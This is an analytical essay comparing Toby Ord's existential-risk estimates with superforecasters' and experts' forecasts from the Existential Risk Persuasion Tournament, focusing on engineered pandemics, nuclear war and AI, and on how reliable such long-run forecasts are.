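# Superforecasters and Toby Ord on extinction risk from engineered pandemics and nuclear war

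## What did Ord and the superforecasters each estimate, and how large is the gap?

An existential risk is a risk of wiping out humanity or permanently ruining its prospects. No such catastrophe has happened yet, so researchers cannot calculate its probability from the historical record and have to rely on judgment. Two sets of estimates are especially well known. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord published his in *The Precipice* (2020), and the Forecasting Research Institute collected the other set from 169 people in 2022. About half were superforecasters, generalists with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly on questions that resolve within about two years.

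Ord's estimates are higher than the superforecasters', but the size of the gap varies by risk. His estimate is several hundred times theirs for engineered pandemics and about twenty times theirs for artificial intelligence. For nuclear war, the two estimates are nearly the same.

### Ord's estimates

Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction is the clearest case, but the definition also includes a permanent collapse of civilisation and an inescapable dystopia. Billions of people could still be alive after an existential catastrophe.

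Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe in the hundred years after the book at 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war and 1 in 10 from "unaligned" AI (roughly, AI whose goals conflict with human ones). His total for all sources is 1 in 6. MichaelA's *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* (2020) lists some less-discussed risks included in that total: 1 in 30 for unforeseen human-made dangers, 1 in 50 for a mixed group that includes nanotechnology and dystopias, and 1 in 1,000 for climate change. Ord put naturally arising pandemics at only 1 in 10,000. By his estimates, nearly all the danger is human-made, and he told Axios in *What existential risk can teach us about the coronavirus pandemic* (2020) that most of our efforts should go toward human-made risks.

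Ord wrote that readers should not take his figures as completely objective and that each "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". For engineered pandemics that means a range from about 1 in 90 to 1 in 10, and for nuclear war from about 1 in 3,000 to 3 in 1,000. MichaelA found this margin surprisingly precise for such a subject. A commenter on the essay suggested that Ord may only mean his figures are right to the nearest power of ten, since rounding that way can produce an error of up to the square root of 10, or roughly 3.

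The scope of Ord's 1 in 10 estimate for AI is also unclear. He writes mostly about a system that seizes control of the future, but he also mentions deliberate misuse and a slow handover of power to machines, and MichaelA could not tell whether the estimate includes them.

### The tournament

Ord's book was one of the reasons for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the institute ran from June to October 2022 and reported on in 2023. Ezra Karger, an economist and one of the institute's research directors, said in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that many people were citing Ord's numbers, which were the forecasts of one person who could not know every field he covered. Karger and the psychologist Philip Tetlock wanted to know what a large group would say.

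The group consisted of 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Some of the institute's own pages reverse these numbers, including a post on the AI results that Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute. But her table shows that 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions, so there cannot have been only 80.

The superforecasters had either earned the label in a 2015 study or done very well in later short-run tournaments. To find experts, the Forecasting Research Institute advertised and wrote to university departments, research labs and organisations that work on existential risk. About 500 people applied, and research assistants decided who counted as an expert in which field. Karger calls the result a convenience sample. According to the full report, as quoted by a reader commenting on the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, about 42% of the experts had attended an effective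 altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Worry about existential risk is common in that movement. Another reader of the report noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

Participants worked through four stages. They first forecast alone, then revised their forecasts in separate teams of superforecasters and experts. In the third stage, the institute merged the teams so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other. In the last, each team looked at other teams' forecasts and revised again. Participants wrote down their reasons at every stage, and the institute paid bonuses for reasons that persuaded others, but the bonuses had little effect. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion, neither group had materially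 changed the other's views.

In the main questions, extinction meant a fall in the world population to below 5,000 people, and catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of all humans within five years. Participants gave a probability of each by 2030, 2050 and 2100, and the institute reports each group's median. For 2100, the median superforecaster gave a 9% chance of catastrophe and a 1% chance of extinction from any source, while the median expert gave 20% and 6%. The superforecasters put the chance of a catastrophe caused by nuclear weapons alone at 4%.

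#### Paying for forecasts about 2100

For the short-run questions, the institute set money aside for bonuses in 2024 and 2030, under a scoring rule designed so that an honest forecast earns the most on average. It could not wait until 2100 to pay forecasters for accuracy on the long-run questions, so it used reciprocal scoring, in which forecasters earn money for predicting what other forecasters will say.

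In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) explain why this might draw out honest and careful answers. Suppose Anna, Bob and Charlie must each say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize only if all three give the same number. The weakness of the scheme is that any shared answer wins, so they could all write zero, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. But suppose Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious modelling, and all three expect it to give everyone the same answer. Then Bob and Charlie do best by modelling too. In practice, the paper proposes that organisers recruit people with strong track records, split them into two separate teams and pay each forecaster more the closer she comes to the other team's median.

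The argument depends on those assumptions. Forecasters can gain by copying a bias they think the others share, or by ignoring something only they know. Karger and colleagues reply that a forecaster is unlikely to gain by betting on a shared bias among people with good records, and that private knowledge is rare in big teams: if each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all 50 miss it is about 0.5%. They also tested the method on questions with known answers. Members of the public who had to predict superforecasters' answers did about as well as people scored against the truth, and both groups did better than a third group with no incentive. Those were short-run questions, and nobody has been able to run the same check on questions about 2100.

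On each long-run question, participants gave their own belief, with no money attached, and separately predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say, which reciprocal scoring rewarded. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the tournament report concentrates on the unpaid beliefs. The medians that people quote against Ord are therefore answers that reciprocal scoring did not directly reward, though they are sincere as far as anyone can tell.

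#### The pandemic questions

The institute's funders worried that a long debate about how a pathogen might kill nearly everyone would produce information hazards, meaning knowledge whose spread could help someone do harm. The institute therefore kept the questions on extinction and catastrophe from pathogens out of the tournament itself. It asked them in one survey before the tournament and another after it, with no discussion and no written reasons.

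Participation fell between the two surveys. Bridget Williams, who wrote up the biological results with the institute, reports that 14 biorisk experts answered the first survey and 7 the second. She gives the number of superforecasters in the second survey as 73 in her text and 77 in her table. The 0.01% figure for extinction from engineered pathogens comes from that second survey. Ord and the superforecasters differ most on this risk, but the superforecasters left no record of their reasoning about the question itself.

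### The figures side by side

Ord's estimates and the superforecasters' are hard to compare directly because they answer different questions. Ord's include permanent collapse and permanent dystopia, which the tournament's extinction question did not count. His estimates also run to 2120, twenty years past the tournament's last date.

We can correct for the difference in dates if we assume the risk is the same every year. There are 78 years from the end of 2022 to the end of 2100, so the chance of surviving that period is the chance of surviving 100 years raised to the power 0.78. Ord's pandemic estimate becomes 1 − (29/30)^0.78, or about 2.6%. The same calculation lowers his estimate for nuclear war from 0.1% to 0.078% and his estimate for AI from 10% to 7.9%.

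| Source of risk | Ord, 100 years | Ord, scaled to 78 years | Superforecasters, by 2100 | Domain experts, by 2100 | Ord ÷ superforecasters, as published | Ord ÷ superforecasters, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemics | 3.3% | 2.6% | 0.01% | about 1% (pathogens of all kinds; 7 people) | 330 | 260 |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.078% | 0.074% | 0.55% | 1.4 | 1.05 |
| AI | 10% | 7.9% | 0.38% | 3% | 26 | 21 |
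| All sources | 16.7% | 13% | 1% | 6% (all experts) | 17 | 13 |

*Ord's figures are for existential catastrophe. The others are median forecasts of extinction.*

Ord's and the superforecasters' estimates for nuclear war, 0.078% and 0.074%, are practically the same, so the common description of a large gap here is wrong. Hadshar comes close to this mistake when she writes that they agree on the ratios between AI, nuclear and natural risks but not on their absolute size. In fact, their ratios of AI to nuclear risk differ widely, since Ord rates AI a hundred times as dangerous as nuclear war and the superforecasters rate it about five times as dangerous.

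The difference in definitions strengthens the point, because some of Ord's 0.078% presumably belongs to wars that leave survivors but no recovery. Without those wars, his figure would fall below the superforecasters'. Their question was slightly wider than his in one respect. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk*, it covered any use of nuclear weapons, including by terrorists, though few people think terrorists could cause extinction. On an identical question, the superforecasters might well give a higher estimate than Ord.

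The 13 nuclear experts gave a median estimate of 0.55% for nuclear war, which is 5.5 times Ord's published figure and seven times the scaled one, even though they were forecasting a narrower outcome than he was. The superforecasters' median is within Ord's own margin of error, so he is not the alarmist in this comparison when it comes to nuclear weapons.

After adjusting for the different dates, Ord's estimate for AI is still about 21 times the superforecasters'. The AI experts' estimate of 3% is much closer to his. Ord's scaled figure is 2.6 times as high, which is within the factor of 3 he allowed for error. The totals are less informative because the institute asked about total risk as a separate question, and Ord's 1 in 6 includes sizeable risks, such as unforeseen dangers, that have no counterpart in the tournament.

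For engineered pandemics, no adjustment comes close to closing the gap. Dropping the assumption of a constant yearly risk makes little difference, since Ord's estimate would still be about 170 times the superforecasters' if half the risk fell in the last two decades before 2120. His margin of error does not help much either, because a third of his scaled estimate is still almost 90 times theirs. The definition could matter more, because nobody knows how much of the 1 in 30 Ord would assign to extinction itself. But if it were only a tenth, his estimate would still be 26 times theirs. The gap would close entirely only if extinction made up about one in 260 of the pandemic catastrophes he has in mind.

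Ord and the superforecasters also rank the two extinction risks in opposite order, as readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noticed. Ord rates the risk from engineered pandemics 33 times as high as the risk from nuclear war, while the superforecasters rate the risk from nuclear war about seven times as high as the risk from engineered pandemics.

The biorisk experts were closer to Ord than the superforecasters were. They put the risk from pathogens of all kinds at 1.01%, about a third of Ord's published figure and some 84 times the superforecasters' 0.012% for the same question. But seven experts are too few to support a firm conclusion, and Williams warns that they are unlikely to be representative of the field because the institute deliberately recruited some experts with an interest in existential risk.

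Ord's estimate for natural pandemics, 0.01%, is only five or six times the superforecasters' 0.0018%, before any correction for dates. For engineered pandemics, the estimates differ by a factor of hundreds.

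## Why do they disagree about engineered pandemics and nearly agree about nuclear war?

Ord rates natural pandemics as a small risk because humanity has already survived about 2,000 centuries of natural hazards. If those hazards had a 1% chance of ending the species each century, we would almost certainly not be here. That argument does not apply to pathogens that people design, so Ord has to estimate their risk from what people have done so far and what they may become able to do.

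### Ord's case on engineered pandemics

Some of the danger comes from accidents. In 2007 the foot-and-mouth virus leaked from a British research facility through a badly maintained pipe, and it leaked again two weeks after the laboratory got its licence back. Ord concludes from such cases that even the highest level of containment is not good enough for pathogens that could cause a pandemic as bad as the 1918 flu. He worries particularly about gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a pathogen deadlier or more infectious to study it. But in an interview with Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, he said that this research accounts for little of his 1 in 30 estimate, since the altered pathogens are still close to wild ones and would be unlikely to kill everyone.

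State weapons programmes alarm Ord more, because their scientists are trying to make diseases worse. The Soviet programme employed 9,000 scientists and continued for years after the country signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons. When Ord's book came out, the convention had four employees and a smaller budget than an average McDonald's. Ord acknowledges there is no evidence that anyone has tried to make a pathogen that could threaten all of humanity, but he thinks deterrence could give a state a reason to try.

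Biological weapons have killed few people so far, but Ord does not find this very reassuring, because the record is short and he thinks the deaths may follow a power law. Under a power law, huge events are rare but much more common than under a bell curve, and a few of them can account for most of the deaths. A century with few deaths is therefore weak evidence about the worst case.

Ord guesses that individuals and small groups who want to kill everyone pose more of the risk over the century than states do. Such people are now the least capable of the possible attackers, but biotechnology is getting cheaper and easier. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that students can now repeat some prize-winning techniques about a year after their invention. The number of people able to do great harm could grow by a factor of thousands or millions, raising the chance that one of them wants to. As evidence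 that the motive exists, he cites Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that killed 22 people in chemical attacks and tried but failed to make a biological weapon.

Ord also left part of his case out of the book. Asked how much he had held back about the worst possibilities, he answered "quite a lot", because a list of them could help an attacker. He added that nobody should simply trust people who say they have heard scary things, so outsiders can judge only the published argument.

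### Thorstad's objection

In *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) accepts most of Ord's facts but denies that they support a risk anywhere near 1 in 30. The laboratory escapes show that an accident could start something like the 1918 flu, but that flu did not come close to ending humanity's prospects. Thorstad cites a thousand-page report on gain-of-function research that the US government commissioned in 2014. The worst case it modelled was 80 million deaths, which would be horrifying but would leave about 99% of people alive.

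Thorstad also thinks Ord is selective about the Soviet programme. Ord describes its size and accidents but not its results, and a weapons expert whom Thorstad quotes judged that in 20 years the programme never produced a weapon that would change the outcome of a battle. On the power law, Thorstad says the published estimate most favourable to Ord is still orders of magnitude below Ord's own. He also disputes that Aum Shinrikyo wanted to destroy humanity. Even if it did, the example would only establish a motive. Ord would still need to show that cheaper biotechnology will give such a group the means.

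A commenter on Thorstad's essay replied that Ord is making a claim about the whole century. Amateur biology in 2085 may be far more dangerous than it was in 2023, and nobody can have empirical evidence about it yet. The Soviet failures are a poor guide because those scientists used the biology of the 1980s. Another commenter answered that we can still learn something from present trends. For example, researchers could check whether laboratory accidents become more common as DNA sequencing gets cheaper. Vaccines and protective equipment will also improve, so it is not obvious how the balance between the dangers and the defences will change.

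The point about 2085 is a good reply to anyone who says the risk must be tiny. It gives much less support to Ord's number, because it would support 1 in 300 just as well as 1 in 30. The tournament forecasts, which participants gave for several dates, also lend it little support. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) converts their forecasts of an engineered pathogen killing more than 1% of humanity into yearly risks. The superforecasters' yearly risk stays nearly level, at 0.04% up to 2030, 0.06% from then until 2050, and 0.05% for the rest of the century. The biorisk experts' figure roughly doubles, from 0.18% to 0.35%, and then drops to 0.05% after 2050. Neither group seems to have expected 2085 to be more dangerous than 2040, although participants may not have checked that their answers for different dates were consistent.

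### What the forecasters argued

The superforecasters recorded no reasons for their extinction forecasts on pathogens, so the best evidence of their thinking is what the teams wrote about smaller biological events. Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* summarises those discussions.

Most forecasters started from base rates, meaning how often such events have happened. They counted only attacks that would have met the terms of the question and ignored failed attempts, which gave a base rate of zero for most questions about biological weapons. The main exception was state attacks that killed at least 1,000 people, because Japan used biological weapons against China in the Second World War.

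Many forecasters also doubted that anyone would want these weapons. A pathogen is hard to aim, developing one is difficult and expensive, and one forecaster could not see why a state would bother when there are "so many other ways to kill people". This argument is reasonable for governments but much weaker for groups that want to kill indiscriminately, where Ord puts more of the risk. Some forecasters mentioned such groups as an exception.

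Better medicine came up mainly in the discussion of natural outbreaks. Several teams calculated that, at the historical rate, a natural pathogen would have a 20–24% chance of killing more than 1% of humanity by 2100. The superforecasters' median was 3.63%, and the usual reasons for going lower were vaccines, antibiotics and disease surveillance. Those defences would also help against some engineered pathogens, but a designer could try to evade them.

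The teams considered Ord's main worry. Most expected technology to increase the number of people able to make a dangerous pathogen, and several forecasters thought making one would be easier than defending against it. They disagreed about how hard it is to make a pathogen that is both lethal and contagious enough, and whether anyone would succeed in using it.

On attacks of middling size, the superforecasters were actually more worried than the biorisk experts. Their medians add up to about 0.19 expected attacks with more than 100,000 deaths by 2050, mostly by states, while the median biorisk expert expected none. They also expected slightly more deadly laboratory escapes. The large disagreement appears only at the top of the scale:

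| An engineered pathogen, by 2100, kills | Superforecasters | Biorisk experts | Experts ÷ superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| more than 1% of humanity | 4% | 10.25% | 2.6 |
| more than 10% of humanity | 0.8% | 3% | 3.8 |
| all but 5,000 people | 0.01% | 1% | 100 |

*Median forecasts. The first row comes from the tournament itself and the other two from the survey after it.*

The superforecasters' figures imply that about one in 80 pandemics that killed a tenth of humanity would go on to kill nearly everyone, and the experts' figures imply one in three. These ratios are rough because they come from dividing one median by another, and only seven experts answered the later survey. Williams suggests that one or both groups may not have connected their overall estimates with their estimates of particular routes to disaster. Alternatively, the experts may have been thinking of routes that the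 questions left out, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen.

The superforecasters and Ord disagree mostly about whether a terrible pandemic could cause human extinction, and neither side has published much reasoning on this question for fear of helping an attacker.

### Nuclear war

Ord has been much more open about how he reached his nuclear estimate. He told Wiblin and colleagues that he puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war in the next century at about 5%, and the chance that such a war would end humanity's potential at about 2%. Multiplying them gives 1 in 1,000.

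The superforecasters' answers break down in almost the same way. Ord's 5% chance of a full-scale war becomes 3.9% over the tournament's 78 years, and the superforecasters gave a 4% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than a tenth of humanity. Their 0.074% for extinction is about 1.9% of that, close to Ord's 2%. A full-scale war and the death of a tenth of humanity are not quite the same event, but the match suggests that the two sides agree about both steps rather than reaching similar totals by luck.

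Ord started his research expecting to find a higher risk from nuclear war. The main known way such a war could threaten everyone is nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities rises into the upper atmosphere, blocks sunlight and ruins harvests. The astronomer Carl Sagan thought this could cause extinction. Ord changed his mind because the scientists now working on nuclear winter, who might be expected to hold the most extreme views, do not see how it could cause extinction. New Zealand is unlikely to be a major target, and its people could fish. Ord finds it hard to explain why industrial society would collapse there.

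Most of the rest of Ord's 2% is for things nobody has thought of or built yet. Nuclear weapons had existed for 38 years before anyone proposed nuclear winter, so other effects could still be undiscovered. A future arms race could also produce ten or a hundred times as many weapons. In addition to the 1 in 1,000, he thinks the prospect of war between great powers effectively adds more than a percentage point of existential risk over the century, because such a war would make other risks worse.

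In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord said that nuclear risk had gone up. Russia had invaded Ukraine, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals was due to expire in two years, and the MacArthur Foundation, which had provided about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear arms reduction, had pulled out. He had kept his estimate low partly because no known scientific pathway led from current arsenals to extinction, but he now expected the arsenals to grow. Ord made his estimate before the invasion and the superforecasters made theirs after it, so an updated figure from him might well be higher than theirs.

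Ord described the change in pandemic risk as mixed. Scientists had produced several Covid vaccines within a year, much faster than any earlier vaccine, and he was excited about cleaner indoor air and sequencing methods that can detect unknown pathogens. But governments had spent little on preparing for the next pandemic, and language models could help more people learn to cause one. He also named gain-of-function research as one of the sources of extreme pandemics that had worried him most in the book, which is hard to reconcile with his remark in 2020 that little of the risk came from it. He gave no new probabilities and said that none of the old ones had changed much.

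### Why they rank the two risks in opposite order

Ord considers engineered pandemics much more dangerous than nuclear war, and the superforecasters think the reverse. Williams reports that the tournament's experts as a whole also put biological risk below both nuclear war and AI. She says the same of the domain experts, but their median forecast for extinction was higher for pathogens (about 1%) than for nuclear war (0.55%).

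Much of this probably comes from how each side treats a lack of precedent. When Wiblin and colleagues asked Ord whether he gave higher estimates to less familiar risks, he agreed that there was a strong connection. Without a long record to show that a risk is low, it could still be high. Ord said that for AI he considers a broad range of possible values for the true risk and reports their average. Such an average can be high even when the most likely value is low. Suppose someone is 90% sure that the risk from engineered pandemics is 0.01%, and thinks there is a 10% chance that it is 30%. Her overall estimate should be about 3%, close to Ord's, although she thinks the superforecasters are probably right.

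By contrast, a forecaster who starts from base rates gives an event that has never happened a starting probability near zero, and needs a good argument to raise it. There is more evidence for both methods to use on nuclear war, including decades of crises and research on the aftermath, so it is less surprising that they give similar answers.

### How much the definitions explain

Some of the gap could come from Ord's wider definition, which includes permanent collapse. For pandemics, though, this can explain only part of it. The superforecasters gave a 0.8% chance to an engineered pathogen killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. It is hard to see how a much smaller pandemic could cause permanent collapse, so even if every one of these did, their figure for existential catastrophe would be 0.8%. Ord's estimate for the same period is 2.6%, more than three times as high. The assumption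 is also very generous, since the Black Death killed around a third of Europeans without causing European civilisation to collapse, as Ord points out.

The same test gives a very different result for nuclear war. The superforecasters put catastrophe at 4%, about fifty times Ord's scaled estimate of 0.078% for existential catastrophe, so a small change in their beliefs about recovery would matter a lot. If they thought one in a hundred catastrophes short of extinction would lead to permanent collapse, their total existential risk would be about 0.11%, still close to Ord's. At one in ten, it would be about 0.47%, six times his.

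The tournament did not ask about recovery from collapse, so we do not know how likely the superforecasters think it is. Ord, who defines collapse as the loss of civilisation everywhere, is fairly optimistic about recovery and notes that civilisation arose independently more than five times. But he told Wiblin and colleagues that some people put the chance of recovery at 99.9% and others at 10%, with very little evidence to decide between them. The close agreement on nuclear war therefore depends on an untested assumption about recovery, whereas the disagreement on pandemics remains under any plausible assumption about collapse.

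### Newer forecasts about AI and epidemics

Since the tournament, the institute has asked more specific questions about biological risk. In a 2025 study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. They estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how much that chance would change if large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, reached various levels of skill.

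The median expert gave 0.3% for the year, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the best of several teams of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The Forecasting Research Institute describes the superforecasters' results as similar but doesn't give their median. In the tournament, by contrast, superforecasters' and biorisk experts' estimates of extinction risk differed by a factor of a hundred.

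The median participant did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that o3 got 43.8% of the test's questions right, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to suit their specialities. The experts who made forecasts thought precautions would greatly reduce the risk. In a scenario where AI enabled half of non-experts to do difficult virology, they put the yearly risk at 1.25%, or 0.4% if AI companies added strong safeguards and suppliers of synthetic DNA had to screen their customers and orders.

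Taken literally, the crossed threshold would raise the median expert's forecast to 1.5%, but later forecasts did not rise that far. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people, 30 of them superforecasters, in connection with a trial of whether AI helps novices with laboratory work. The median forecast for a human-caused outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%, on a slightly broader definition that also counted outbreaks costing $1 trillion. Respondents disagreed widely, with the middle half of the answers running from 0.005% to 1%.

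The trial gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three basic laboratory tasks. The completion rate for all three was 6.6% among those with only internet access and 5.2% among those who also had AI models from summer 2025, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The median forecasts had been 12% and 27%, respectively. Superforecasters came closest, with 8% and 16%, and virologists were furthest off. After seeing the results, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the probability of a human-caused outbreak from 0.3% to 0.2%. They said they would raise it to 0.7% if AI made novices five times as successful in a repeat of the trial with newer models.

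These forecasts are about epidemics far smaller than the ones Ord has in mind. An outbreak that killed 100,000 people would kill about one person in 80,000. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) estimated the danger from lone attackers and very small groups. The epidemics in his model kill between 100,000 and 10 million people, or at most about one person in 800. The median estimate from six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed his work was a 0.1% chance of such an epidemic each year, or 0.6% if AI gave attackers substantial help.

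Estimating the risk of extinction from these numbers requires knowing what fraction of human-caused epidemics would become vastly worse. If the risk of a human-caused epidemic stayed at 0.3% a year for a century, Ord's 1 in 30 would require about one in nine of those epidemics to end humanity's prospects. The superforecasters' 0.01% by 2100 would require about one in 2,300 to end in extinction. AI could make epidemics several times more likely, but that wouldn't show which fraction is closer to the truth.

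## How far can superforecasters be trusted on extinction?

The case for trusting superforecasters on extinction begins with their record on other subjects. From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, sponsored four large forecasting tournaments on geopolitics. According to *Improving Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, IARPA supported five university teams seeking the best ways to collect and combine forecasts from crowds. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the tournaments showed that keeping score over time can identify people who forecast much better than the baselines. In the interview published by Rodriguez and Harris, Karger said that ordinary people in Tetlock's project were as accurate as experts in some fields, and perhaps more accurate.

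Superforecasters are still a common yardstick for short-run forecasting, although AI may have caught up with them. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that AI models had matched them on a test called ForecastBench. According to *The copier line* (2026), Good Judgment, the company that grew out of Tetlock's project, objected that the superforecasters had made their forecasts in a single round in July 2024, so newer and newer models were being compared with a two-year-old result.

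None of this record covers events decades away, and Tetlock doubted that forecasts much beyond two years would be useful. Three months before the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback is slow and good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find.

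There is a second argument for low estimates from the tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in 2023 that, among both experts and superforecasters, those who best predicted other participants' forecasts gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. For extinction from AI, the top fifth of superforecasters on this measure had a median of 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for superforecasters as a whole. If people who are good at predicting others' forecasts are also good at predicting the world, the low estimates deserve extra weight. The institute says there is some evidence of such a link on short-run questions, but it is unclear whether it extends to long-run ones.

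Superforecasters did better than experts at this task only because they were better at predicting each other's forecasts. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts' forecasts. The institute acknowledges that superforecasters may have had this advantage because they are a fairly small social group and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts.

That would not explain why the less worried experts also scored well. They may have done so because people often assume that others think as they do. Most participants gave low figures, so someone whose own figure was low could predict the medians well by assuming that everyone agreed with her. Someone who thought extinction fairly likely would guess too high if she made the same assumption.

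### The 2025 accuracy study

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, so the Forecasting Research Institute could check the forecasts' accuracy. The questions covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, roughly the gap between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and the difference could easily be chance. Superforecasters and experts were both far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of participants.

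However, individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. This gave weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but not that it beat the trend rule. The institute explains that the rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Such rules are useless for forecasting extinction, because "no change" would be correct every year until extinction happened.

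AI was the forecasters' most striking failure:

| AI result that occurred | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
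| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Superforecasters had made the same mistake before. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes an experiment by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who tracked forecasts of AI test scores from 2021 to 2023. The superforecasters, who took part through the platform Hypermind, underestimated the scores the most. Machine-learning researchers did better in the second year, but the superforecasters still guessed too low.

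Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts had expected faster technological change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.

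The most important result for judging the extinction estimates is the institute's comparison of each participant's short-run accuracy with their estimates of the long-run risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Skill on the short-run questions therefore gives little reason to prefer the superforecasters' 0.01% for engineered pandemics to the biorisk experts' 1%, or the reverse. Accuracy on 38 questions is a noisy measure of skill, so the comparison could have missed a modest relationship. But using the superforecasters' record as evidence for their extinction estimates requires such a relationship, and so far none has been found.

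### Very small probabilities

Even a long record of good forecasts is a weak test of how well someone estimates very small probabilities. Suppose one forecaster gives each of a set of unlikely events a 1% chance and another gives each 0.01%, the same disagreement as between the biorisk experts and the superforecasters. If the first forecaster is right and the events are independent, there would need to be about 300 events for a 95% chance that at least one happens, because 0.99^300 is about 0.05. With only a few dozen events, probably none would happen, and both forecasters would look accurate.

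Researchers also have trouble finding out what people believe about such small chances. Karger told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains", and that the tournament's figures could be too high or too low.

A survey of the public showed how large the problem can be. The institute asked 912 college graduates for the probability of human extinction by 2100, and the median answer was 5%. In a follow-up, it showed people from the same sample ten examples of probabilities, including the chance of dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and of a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million), then asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million, about 750,000 times lower. The median for extinction caused by AI fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

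The follow-up both added examples and asked for odds, and the examples alone could have led people to give tiny numbers. A reader of the institute's announcement suggested giving one group the same unlikely examples as percentages, and another group more ordinary examples as odds. Whatever lowered the estimates, the respondents probably had no settled view of the risk before they were asked.

The institute did not try the odds format on superforecasters or experts. One of its employees, writing in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on both, because most of the experts had already formed views and superforecasters are more used to probabilities. This is plausible, but as another reader replied, a much smaller effect could still be enormous. If the odds format lowered the superforecasters' answers by a factor of only ten, their estimate for nuclear war would drop from 0.074% to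 about 0.007% and would no longer be close to Ord's.

The answer format is unlikely to explain why Ord's estimate for pandemics is so much higher. He gives his estimates as odds, while the tournament's participants gave percentages, and survey respondents gave lower estimates when they answered in odds.

Earlier estimates may also have influenced participants' forecasts. Readers of the full report noticed that the background material on AI risk listed seven earlier estimates, of which four were 5% and one was 10%. One participant, who put the risk of extinction from AI at 22%, thought many others had treated Ord's 10% as the pessimist's answer and had not wanted to go above it. To the extent that this happened, the tournament was not an independent check on Ord's estimates.

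### Median or mean

The institute reports medians, but summarising the same forecasts differently can give a very different answer. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, analysed the nuclear forecasts of all participants, superforecasters and experts together. He excluded forecasts of exactly zero and converted the rest into yearly risks. The median yearly risk corresponds to a 0.1% chance of extinction by 2100.

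The participants' mean forecast for nuclear war is more than ten times as high. Compounding Grilo's mean yearly risk over 78 years gives 1.6%. This slightly overstates the mean of the original forecasts, because averaging yearly risks gives extra weight to the participants with the highest totals. Grilo's figures imply that the mean of the original forecasts is between about 1.2% and 1.5%, or 15 to 19 times Ord's scaled estimate.

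A few people account for most of the difference. The highest forecast was a 50% chance of extinction from nuclear war, and that one answer makes up more than a fifth of the mean. The 95th percentile was about 4%, and the 5th was about 1 in 140,000.

Ten of the 161 people who answered the nuclear question gave a probability of exactly zero, and eight of them were superforecasters. Five people, all superforecasters, gave zero for extinction from any cause. Grilo calls such answers nonsensical because nobody can be infinitely confident that humanity will survive, though he supposes these people meant that the risk was astronomically low. That charitable reading is probably right, but the difference between zero and a very small number is central to estimating extinction risk, and superforecasters are supposed to be unusually careful with probabilities.

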